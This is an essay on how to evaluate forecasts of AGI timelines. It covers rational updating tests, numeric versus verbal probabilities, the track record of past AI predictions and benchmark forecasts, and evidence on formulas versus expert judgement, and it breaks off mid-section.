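The scenarios may have influenced the answers too. A reader who raised the original complaint objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious, because it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Someone who takes the slow scenario as the least that could happen may give the faster ones too much weight. The institute could test this by showing a random half of the panel a slower version.

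### Judging a forecast by its revisions

We can test a long-range forecaster without waiting for the event. Her probability for a fixed event by a fixed date should not drift in a direction that she, or anyone with the same information, could predict. If she gives AGI a 40% chance by 2040 but expects to say 60% by next summer, she already has reason to say 60%.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, show how to measure this. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in someone's probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If she responds correctly to evidence, her movement should on average equal the fall in her uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain is probably overreacting.

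They illustrate this with a person who watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so her average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty.

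Real forecasters revise their predictions too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 people's changing forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. An AI forecaster who follows the news every day sees a lot of weak evidence, such as product demonstrations, so she could easily make too many small changes and still be slow to respond to a major finding.

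The test works much better for groups than for one person. Someone who starts at 50% would have to swing between 30% and 70% about 17 times before Augenblick and Rabin's cutoff of 2.69 let us rule out, with 95% confidence, that the person was responding correctly to evidence. Augenblick and Rabin believe the true cutoff is lower, but few people have published even five probabilities for the same AGI question.

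A series of dates is harder to judge than a series of probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of expected values is suspicious by itself, because large jumps may be normal if the possible values are far enough apart. Hassabis has moved between "five to ten years" and "two to three years", but this can't show that he overreacted unless he also says how likely he thinks very late dates are.

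Median dates can move later predictably without any mistake in the forecasts. Suppose AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving in each year, given that it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it hasn't arrived after *n* years is 0.95^n, which falls to one half after 13.5 years. At the end of 2026 the median is therefore in mid-2040. If AGI hasn't arrived ten years later, the median is in mid-2050, still 13.5 years away.

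The same forecaster's probability for a fixed date stays the same on average, as it should. At the end of 2026, she gives AGI a 51% chance of arriving by the end of 2040. A year later, there is a 95% chance that her probability will be 49% and a 5% chance that AGI will have arrived and it will be 100%. The average, weighted by those chances, is 51%. If AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, her probability will have fallen to 19%.

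Forecasters weren't necessarily foolish if they always put strong AI thirty years away, as the old joke says. With a constant chance of about 2.3% a year, the median arrival date stays thirty years away until strong AI arrives. But that forecast gives only a 25% chance of sixty years passing without strong AI, so a wait that long is some evidence against the forecast.

Recent forecasts have mostly moved the other way. The 50% date for HLMI has become earlier with each AI Impacts survey, which might mean researchers react too slowly to evidence. But there have been so few surveys that the run could easily be due to chance, and the respondents also changed between them. Even the questions with fixed periods cover different calendar years each time, because AI Impacts counts the periods from the survey date. Asking for the chance of HLMI by the end of 2040 in every survey would make the comparison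 much cleaner.

### Numbers or words

These checks are possible only if forecasters state probabilities. Someone who says only that AGI is "likely fairly soon" can explain away almost any outcome. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) notes that people commonly defend failed forecasts by saying that the event almost happened or that it will still happen eventually. A forecaster who gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 could still use these defences if it didn't arrive, but would get a bad score.

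Words also mean different things to different people. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report later said he had expected people to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy read it as favourable. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* proposes scoring such statements by the probabilities readers infer from them. However, this scores the readers' interpretation, which in Kennedy's case was very different from what the Joint Chiefs believed.

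Friedman and colleagues tested whether numbers add meaningful detail to forecasts, since a defender of words could argue that nobody can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance in world politics. They rounded the tournament's forecasts to a few categories and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. Two categories correspond to calling something just "likely" or "unlikely", three to "low", "medium" and "high", and seven to a scale of terms such as those US intelligence analysts use.

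| Forecasters | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15.0% worse |
| All forecasters | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% worse | 236.1% worse | 562.0% worse |

The superforecasters' average losses look so large partly because their scores were so good to begin with, and partly because a few questions pulled the average up. Their median loss was about 10% with seven categories and 142% with two. But every group, including people who worked alone without training, lost accuracy when its forecasts were made as vague as "likely".

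The results give much less support to fine distinctions. Rounding exact percentages to seven categories barely reduced most people's accuracy. About three quarters of the forecasts were already multiples of five. A forecaster who says 37% for AGI by 2035 probably can't defend the difference from 35% or 40%. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, a forum post, proposes using a forecaster's resolved questions to estimate how much of her precision is noise. No such record exists for AGI dates, so rounding to the nearest five or ten percentage points would be sensible.

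Everyone in the tournament gave numbers, so Friedman and colleagues couldn't compare them with people who had thought in words from the start. The benefit of precision wasn't limited to the shortest-range questions, but no question ran for decades, as AGI forecasts often do. It is reasonable to expect less benefit over 24 years, though there is no obvious reason why "likely" would become a better description than "70%".

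### The danger of undue authority

For Narayanan and Kapoor, the main problem is that readers tend to trust a figure more than a verbal judgement, even if the figure is only a guess. People are used to probabilities that come from a sound method, such as an insurer's records of similar drivers. If someone predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, the listener would ask for evidence. They think people have stopped asking when the subject is extinction from AI.

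Some critics argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. She can point to a reference class of similar past events, but human extinction by AI has none. She can use a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from asteroids, but there is no such theory of technological progress and politics. Otherwise she can only offer her own judgement and ask to be trusted on her record, but no one can have a record of predicting human extinction. In a large 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

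Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such figures, especially policy that is costly or restricts people's freedom. They don't object to the forecasts as research, or to companies using them. A government has to explain its decisions to the people they burden, and citing a 10% forecast does not explain a decision.

This argument is strong against extinction estimates and somewhat weaker against AGI dates. AGI forecasters can look at how long earlier technologies took and at measured trends in what AI can do, but they still have to decide which precedents are relevant, usually by hunch. Their estimates also vary at least as widely, from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

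But replacing the number with words wouldn't solve the problem. "There is a serious chance of AGI by 2035" has no more evidence behind it than "30%", and it is harder to challenge. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities let people see who is consistently accurate, and that governments can use them alongside scenarios and qualitative judgements. Metaculus depends on people valuing such forecasts, but forecasters can be held accountable for any forecast that will resolve, though this argument is weakest for extinction because no one would survive to score the forecast.

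Numbers gain undue authority when people repeat them without their context. LEAP's 23%, for example, looks like a probability of rapid progress when someone quotes it without the question. Forecasters can reduce this risk by always giving the event and the date with the number, and by saying plainly when it is a hunch. A hunch, whether expressed as a number or a phrase, shouldn't be enough to justify a law that restricts people, because such a law needs reasons that others can examine.

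### Ranges and imprecise probabilities

A forecaster who finds "35%" too exact could say "somewhere between 20% and 50%", which philosophers and statisticians call an imprecise probability. A range of years, such as "80% likely to fall between 2030 and 2060", is instead an ordinary forecast that people can check in the usual way.

The width of an imprecise probability shows how much evidence supports it. A person might give 50% both to a fair coin landing heads and to AGI by 2040, but she would be sure of the first figure and could easily change the second. Giving "50%" for the coin and "25% to 75%" for AGI makes that difference clear, while a single number for each hides it.

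Whether the width of a range matters depends on the decision. Aryeh Englander, a researcher quoted in Marcus's newsletter, argues that people should first work out what probability would change what they do. Suppose a city can spend £10 million on a retraining scheme that would save £40 million if AGI arrives by 2035, and nothing otherwise. The scheme is worth its cost if the chance is above 25%. A range of 30% to 60% is as useful here as an exact figure, because all of it is above 25%. If the range is 15% to 50%, the city can't tell whether the scheme is worth funding, and might run a smaller pilot while it waits for better evidence.

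A more radical option is to plan without agreeing on probabilities. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments treat AGI forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first settling how likely it is. This is good advice when preparation is cheap or useful in many futures. But planners still need at least a rough idea of the probabilities to exclude scenarios that are too unlikely, such as an alien landing, and to divide a budget among the rest.

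The main drawback of imprecise probabilities is that they are hard to score. "Between 0% and 100%" can never be wrong, and the Brier score requires a single figure. A forecaster can give a best estimate for scoring as well as a range. She can also make the range checkable by predicting her own future estimate, for example by saying she is 90% sure that her probability will still be between 25% and 50% in a year. If Lifland had published a range like this in August 2026 for his median date, readers could have checked it when he revised the date that November.

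## How earlier forecasts of AI turned out

People have been forecasting AI for more than 75 years. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a computer would pass for a human about 30% of the time in his conversation test. Many such dates have passed, along with the deadlines for newer forecasts about AI's test scores and sales. We can check these forecasts against what happened, which isn't yet possible for forecasts about 2050.

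### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed AI predictions going back to the 1950s. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studied advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions from the literature, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong turned each of these into a single year. He used the midpoint of a range and the median expert's answer in a survey. If someone gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used it unchanged. He also had to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years".

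Counting each forecast as one prediction gives a whole survey the same weight as one journalist's guess. The AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, and most apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014. They were right, but their survey seems to count as only one prediction out of 95.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of 50 years were common. The most common forecast put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, accounting for 21 of the 62 predictions classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer forecasters were repeating old mistakes. However, because human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, they could identify only predictions that were too early, not any that were too late.

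Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This counts against the law, but people may still prefer dates they can hope to live to see, and most working researchers can hope to live another 20 years.

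Armstrong and Sotala made a mistake when they compared experts with non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that they misread a spreadsheet column, and reports that they agree. The column recorded how someone had reached a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. The label "expert authority" covered both experts who gave no reasons beyond their intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison.

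Armstrong and Sotala accidentally compared predictions that were closer to hunches with predictions that came with reasons, and found little difference. Their categories are too muddled to support a firm conclusion. Grace suspects it is fairly random whether people state their reasons on a given occasion, since Kurzweil gave much the same date whether or not he mentioned trends in computer hardware.

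Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | 75 years or more ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups no longer look alike. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away. The data no longer support the claim that experts and non-experts give the same dates, although every group except the last still prefers dates about 20 years away.

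### Forecasts of smaller milestones

Researchers can learn more from forecasts of milestones that arrive within a few years. In 2016, Grace's team asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, after ChatGPT had started writing school essays, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their answers "just right" overall. So AI researchers have not always underestimated progress, even when journalists found it shocking.

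The statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran a series of forecasting contests between 2021 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The superforecasters, who came from the platform Hypermind, were the furthest off. Forecasters on Metaculus and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, as one would hope of people who get prompt feedback, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

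### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of superforecasters on AI began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by September 2025. Forecasters had given low probabilities to four results that AI systems later achieved. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long passages). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

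| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These calculations treat each column as one person's beliefs. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The results were probably closely related, because better language models helped with all of them. Even so, the chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Both groups probably misjudged how fast the models would improve, though they may just have been unlucky.

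The same people expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Companies captured only 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The forecasters were therefore not pessimistic about technology in general, and a rule like "always expect faster progress than the panel does" would have failed here.

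Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts and perhaps slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but no better than extending the trend.

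People's accuracy on these questions had no clear relationship to their views about long-term risks, so the results give little help in choosing between an optimist and a pessimist about 2100. A closer test will come in 2030, when a question resolves on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### LEAP forecasts that events have overtaken

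The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is newer, but AI has already passed some of its forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts from late 2025 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early.

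The 33% score was only five problems out of 15. A commenter on the post noted that the previous top four models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to the three already solved, a smaller advance than the jump in the top score suggests. Even so, the question can't resolve below 33%, so the median forecast for 2026 was much too low.

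Panelists' forecasts of time horizons also look low, since by May a model had nearly reached the length that the median expert expected for the end of 2026. But a result above the median doesn't necessarily show poor calibration, because half of all results should land above a well-calibrated forecaster's median. A result far into the upper tail, or a long run of results above the median on unrelated questions, would be better evidence. Some panelists did expect rapid progress; a quarter of the superforecasters put the 2030 score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems at 60% or more.

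### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compared many groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it by less. He found that company leaders mostly overestimated it a little. His rule of thumb is that what they said would take six months took six to 18 months.

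"A little" is an understatement if the delay was 18 months, or three times as long as promised. Stretching Hassabis's two to three years by the same factors would put AGI two to nine years away. But the factors may not be the same for AGI, because most of the leaders' earlier claims were about much nearer and easier things.

Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%. He now thinks 10% to 20% is the better comparison.

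His results are somewhat less trustworthy because he chose the questions and scored himself. Some of his 2025 forecasts were also informal, so he had to decide afterwards what counted as "on track". He had already argued publicly that AGI might arrive by 2030, and many of his examples come from mathematics and programming, where AI has improved especially fast. A critic who chose household robots or self-driving cars might have found more forecasts that overestimated the speed of progress.

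The timing of the comparison also favours his conclusion. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too slow, but nobody could yet say that it was too fast. Todd admits that his forecast for that date, $225 billion in annualised revenue for leading AI companies, might be too high. LEAP's forecasts for 2030 have the same problem. Scoring forecasts before their deadlines identifies those that were too slow first, whereas Armstrong and Sotala could identify only those that were too fast.

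### A mathematical surprise, if the proof holds

The most striking example of forecasts being too slow is still unconfirmed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve an open problem of this kind until about 2054. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

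On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal AI system had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI says its proof shows that it can. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof.

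International Business Times reported that nobody had independently verified OpenAI's proof of a Millennium Prize problem and that the Clay institute had not accepted it, although Quanta Magazine ran the headline *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). In late October, Todd said that formal validation was still pending and could take several years. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, which makes an ordinary mistake in the argument much less likely. Mathematicians still need to confirm that the statement OpenAI proved in Lean is the one the prize requires.

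If the proof holds, Todd's 7% forecast will have a Brier score of about 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1. The LEAP experts' 60% forecast would score 0.16, although presumably few of them expected a solution within about a year. Todd says Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who saw such progress coming. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

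A confirmed proof would be weaker evidence of a general bias in forecasts than the benchmark results are. Armstrong and Sotala argued in 2012 that people are fairly good at predicting progress that needs only hard work and money, but poor at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when a famous problem will be solved. A forecaster with a sound view of AI could still have been wrong by decades about when one theorem would be proved.

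### Four famous forecasts that came too soon

Well-known individuals have often been wrong in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) labels forecasts by Hinton, Musk, Amodei and Altman "missed". The website is unsigned, uses AI models to check its grades, and says it collects the "loudest" predictions, so its overall hit rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Its short labels also leave out qualifications needed to grade the forecasts fairly.

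Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", and that it was "completely obvious" that within five years "deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The advice was wrong. AI Forecast Ledger cites figures showing that the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Staff numbers don't directly test his prediction about capability, but it was probably wrong too, because an AI that clearly outperformed radiologists across the job by 2021 would have been hard to miss.

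Elon Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". "Smarter" has no agreed test, and by the end of 2025 AI models knew more facts than any person. But they also failed at tasks office workers do every day. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best model completed about 73% of a set of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Musk's forecast was wrong on any ordinary reading of "smarter".

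Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, but he didn't specify whose code. The forecast was wrong for the software industry as a whole, though it may have been only a few months late for Anthropic. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs the company's programming product, said that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of its code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Anthropic's own figure for November 2026 was more than 90%, so Cherny may have been exaggerating or counting differently. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei forecast that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish in six to 12 months, a window that ends in January 2027.

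Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Shoppers and office workers showed little interest in agents. Observer reports that OpenAI's and Perplexity's AI browsers struggled to attract users, and that a trial of OpenAI's checkout feature with Walmart disappointed. But agents became very good at programming and research, and some software companies could reasonably say that agents had changed their output. It is fairer to call the forecast partly right than wrong, though because Altman wrote "may", he could have defended it whatever happened.

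AI Forecast Ledger counts one forecast as correct, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The bet doesn't necessarily show that he expected this to happen, since someone can sensibly bet at good odds on an event he thinks unlikely. Yudkowsky still deserves credit for putting a date and a test on his disagreement with Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who took the other side.

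### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress, contains enough figures to grade in detail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's 2025 figures with what happened and expressed each result as a percentage of the scenario's pace. Overall, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of that pace. At that rate, developments that take 12 months in the scenario would take about 18.5 months in reality.

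The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion forecast. The leading company reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025 rather than in June, as forecast. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, including the prediction that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find many users while specialised programming agents began to change the programming profession.

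The grade depends on how one calculates it. Averaging categories of predictions gives 58% to 66%, while averaging individual predictions gives 75%, with a median of 84%. The pace for METR's 80% time horizon was 104% measured against a typical run of the original model, but 66% against the project's published curve, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their overall estimate to about 75% after seeing more data in July 2026, and Todd cites a later project estimate of 70–90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they published the spreadsheet, so a sceptic can recalculate the result.

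Even a good forecast of this kind would probably have scored a pace below 100%. Todd notes that the scenario showed the course of events its writers thought most likely, not their median forecast. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median falls after the most likely date, so events should usually happen later than the most likely date. More importantly, the grades mostly cover 2025, so they hardly test the scenario's boldest claim, that AI will speed up AI research enough to produce superintelligence within months of automating programming.

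### Whether adoption forecasts erred the other way

These results suggest that people have underestimated what AI would be able to do and overestimated how quickly others would use it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, has similarly remarked that models become impressive as fast as optimists expect but useful only as fast as sceptics expect.

AI Digest's survey for 2025 allows a rough check, because the same 421 people forecast both test scores and effects on the world for that year. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were not typical forecasters.

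| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
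| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |

Forecasters' largest underestimate was of revenue, which depends on people and companies paying to use AI. Some of the error came from the survey, which showed them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Todd reports two similar underestimates. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

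People forecasting AI adoption overestimated consumer agents and public alarm, but underestimated spending and, slightly, use at work. Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption because a few software companies that spend heavily can raise it without most firms changing anything. Todd says that most forecasters expected no large effects on jobs and economic growth by now, and they were right.

The apparent contrast between forecasts of capability and adoption may also reflect who made them. Most of the slow forecasts of capability come from panels, whose medians are little affected by their boldest members. Many of the fast forecasts of adoption come from famous people whose claims attracted attention because they were bold. Musk's forecast was about capability but was far too fast, which fits this explanation better than one based on the subject of the forecast.

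The sample is too small to separate these explanations. It contains dozens of questions, but most of the forecasts that were too slow missed the same run of unusually fast progress in language models since 2022, so the questions provide only a few independent pieces of evidence. A better test would be to ask one panel pairs of questions with the same deadline, such as whether an AI will match radiologists in a hospital trial by 2030 and what share of scans AI will read without a doctor that year. The researchers would have to publish the full list of questions in advance and wait until 2030 before scoring any of them.

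## How to weigh a hunch against a model

Forecasts of AI have too short a record to show whether hunches or explicit models do better. For about a century, psychologists have compared human judgement with formulas on other questions, such as which prisoners will reoffend and which students will do well. In most of these comparisons, a simple formula did at least as well as trained professionals.

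### Formulas against professionals

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess collected 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, including age, type of offence and whether they had ever held a job. He gave each man one point for every fact in his favour. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Burgess also compared his score with two prison psychiatrists' judgements of 1,000 men who had come before the parole board. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports the results.

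| Who predicted | Right when predicting success on parole | Right when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

The margins are small, but the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the score gave a prediction for every man.

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the professionals in all but one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a much larger review by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, combined studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Recht counts 136 predictions in that review. The two methods were about equally accurate in nearly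 half of them, and the professionals were clearly better in fewer than 6%.

The formulas don't need to be sophisticated. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an attempt to predict how professors would later rate 111 psychology graduate students. The formulas used each student's entrance exam score, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college. When Dawes put the three on a common scale and added them, the total had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.38 for a formula with weights fitted to past data, and 0.19 for the admissions committee's ratings.

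The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so its true accuracy could easily have been as good as the formula's. But equal weights also beat the average human judge in the other four data sets that Dawes lists. They can even beat fitted weights, because fitting picks up chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimates that a forecaster may need 15 or 20 past cases per factor before fitting the weights is worthwhile. With less data, choosing sensible factors and adding them up may still work better than an overall impression.

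His explanation is that people are good at choosing and reading the relevant information but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

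### Why this applies only partly to AI dates

Recht argues that formulas beat human judgment in these contests almost by definition. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files and 30 of them will reoffend. Giving each prisoner a 30% chance earns the best (lowest) average Brier score, 0.21. A psychiatrist who says 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half, with no information beyond the files, can expect 0.25, the same score as saying 50% for everyone.

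The best possible forecast is the rate at which the event happens among people whose files contain the same information. A formula can estimate that rate if it has many past cases with known outcomes and the future resembles the past. Meehl also limited his claim to questions with a few possible answers and comparisons in which the formula and the professional had the same information.

METR's trend is explicit, like Burgess's parole score, but Burgess could fit his score to men who had already left prison. AGI has never arrived, so nobody can count how often it followed a given time horizon or level of investment. The evidence on parole and admissions therefore doesn't show that extrapolating time horizons will beat a researcher's hunch about 2035.

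Dawes considered the objection that formulas might do worse over long periods. He replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that nobody had given a reason why formulas should lose accuracy faster than people. But he was writing about outcomes for individuals, such as a student's career, and explicitly set aggregate outcomes aside. Formulas might also lose accuracy faster than people when forecasting AI, because a formula can't detect that conditions have changed. Recht notes that some medical risk scores become ineffective within a few years as patients change, and AI is changing faster than most patient populations.

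The evidence applies better to narrow questions about adoption than to AGI. A company that sells AI agents to thousands of firms will soon know which of them cancelled, and a formula based on their size, industry and early use would probably predict cancellations better than the sales team. For AGI, the evidence is more useful as a guide to combining information. An expert could judge reliability, cost and the pace of research separately, then combine those judgements by a rule she chose beforehand.

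### The broken leg

Meehl's most famous example concerns Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A formula based on his habits gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. Someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula and put the chance near zero.

Meehl accepted that people can notice such things when a formula can't account for them. But he wanted to score people's exceptions together, like any other predictions. Suppose Glotz goes to the cinema on 45 of 50 Fridays, so always predicting that he will go is right 45 times. A colleague overrules that prediction on ten Fridays because Glotz seems tired or the weather is bad, but he stays at home on only three of them. She has corrected three mistakes and made seven new ones, so she is right 41 times. Overruling a yes/no prediction helps only if the exceptions are right more than half the time.

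A war that stopped chip production in Taiwan would justify overruling a model that extrapolates computing power, because the event would be obvious to everyone, the model leaves it out, and people who disagree about AI would still agree that it meant a delay. A feeling that the new agents are different is a much weaker reason. It could be right, but a forecaster who wants to overrule a model because of it should first check how often she felt the same about earlier releases, and what happened next.

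People claim too many exceptions partly because they remember their successes. Dawes recalls that a hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for psychiatric diagnosis because it made obvious errors, although no clinician was known to do better. The staff could see the formula's absurd results, but their own mistakes had probably seemed reasonable at the time. People can also make their predictions come true. A waiter who expects a bad tip may give bad service and get one, and a manager who is sure that AI agents won't work in her department may give them too little access to succeed. Dawes suggests that clinicians write down their predictions in advance, and this would work equally well for anyone who overrules a model of AI progress.

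### A hunch as testimony

Someone who can't inspect the reasoning behind a hunch can still treat it as testimony. A witness's statement is useful if she would be more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. The rule for revising a probability is simplest in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of the statement if false)

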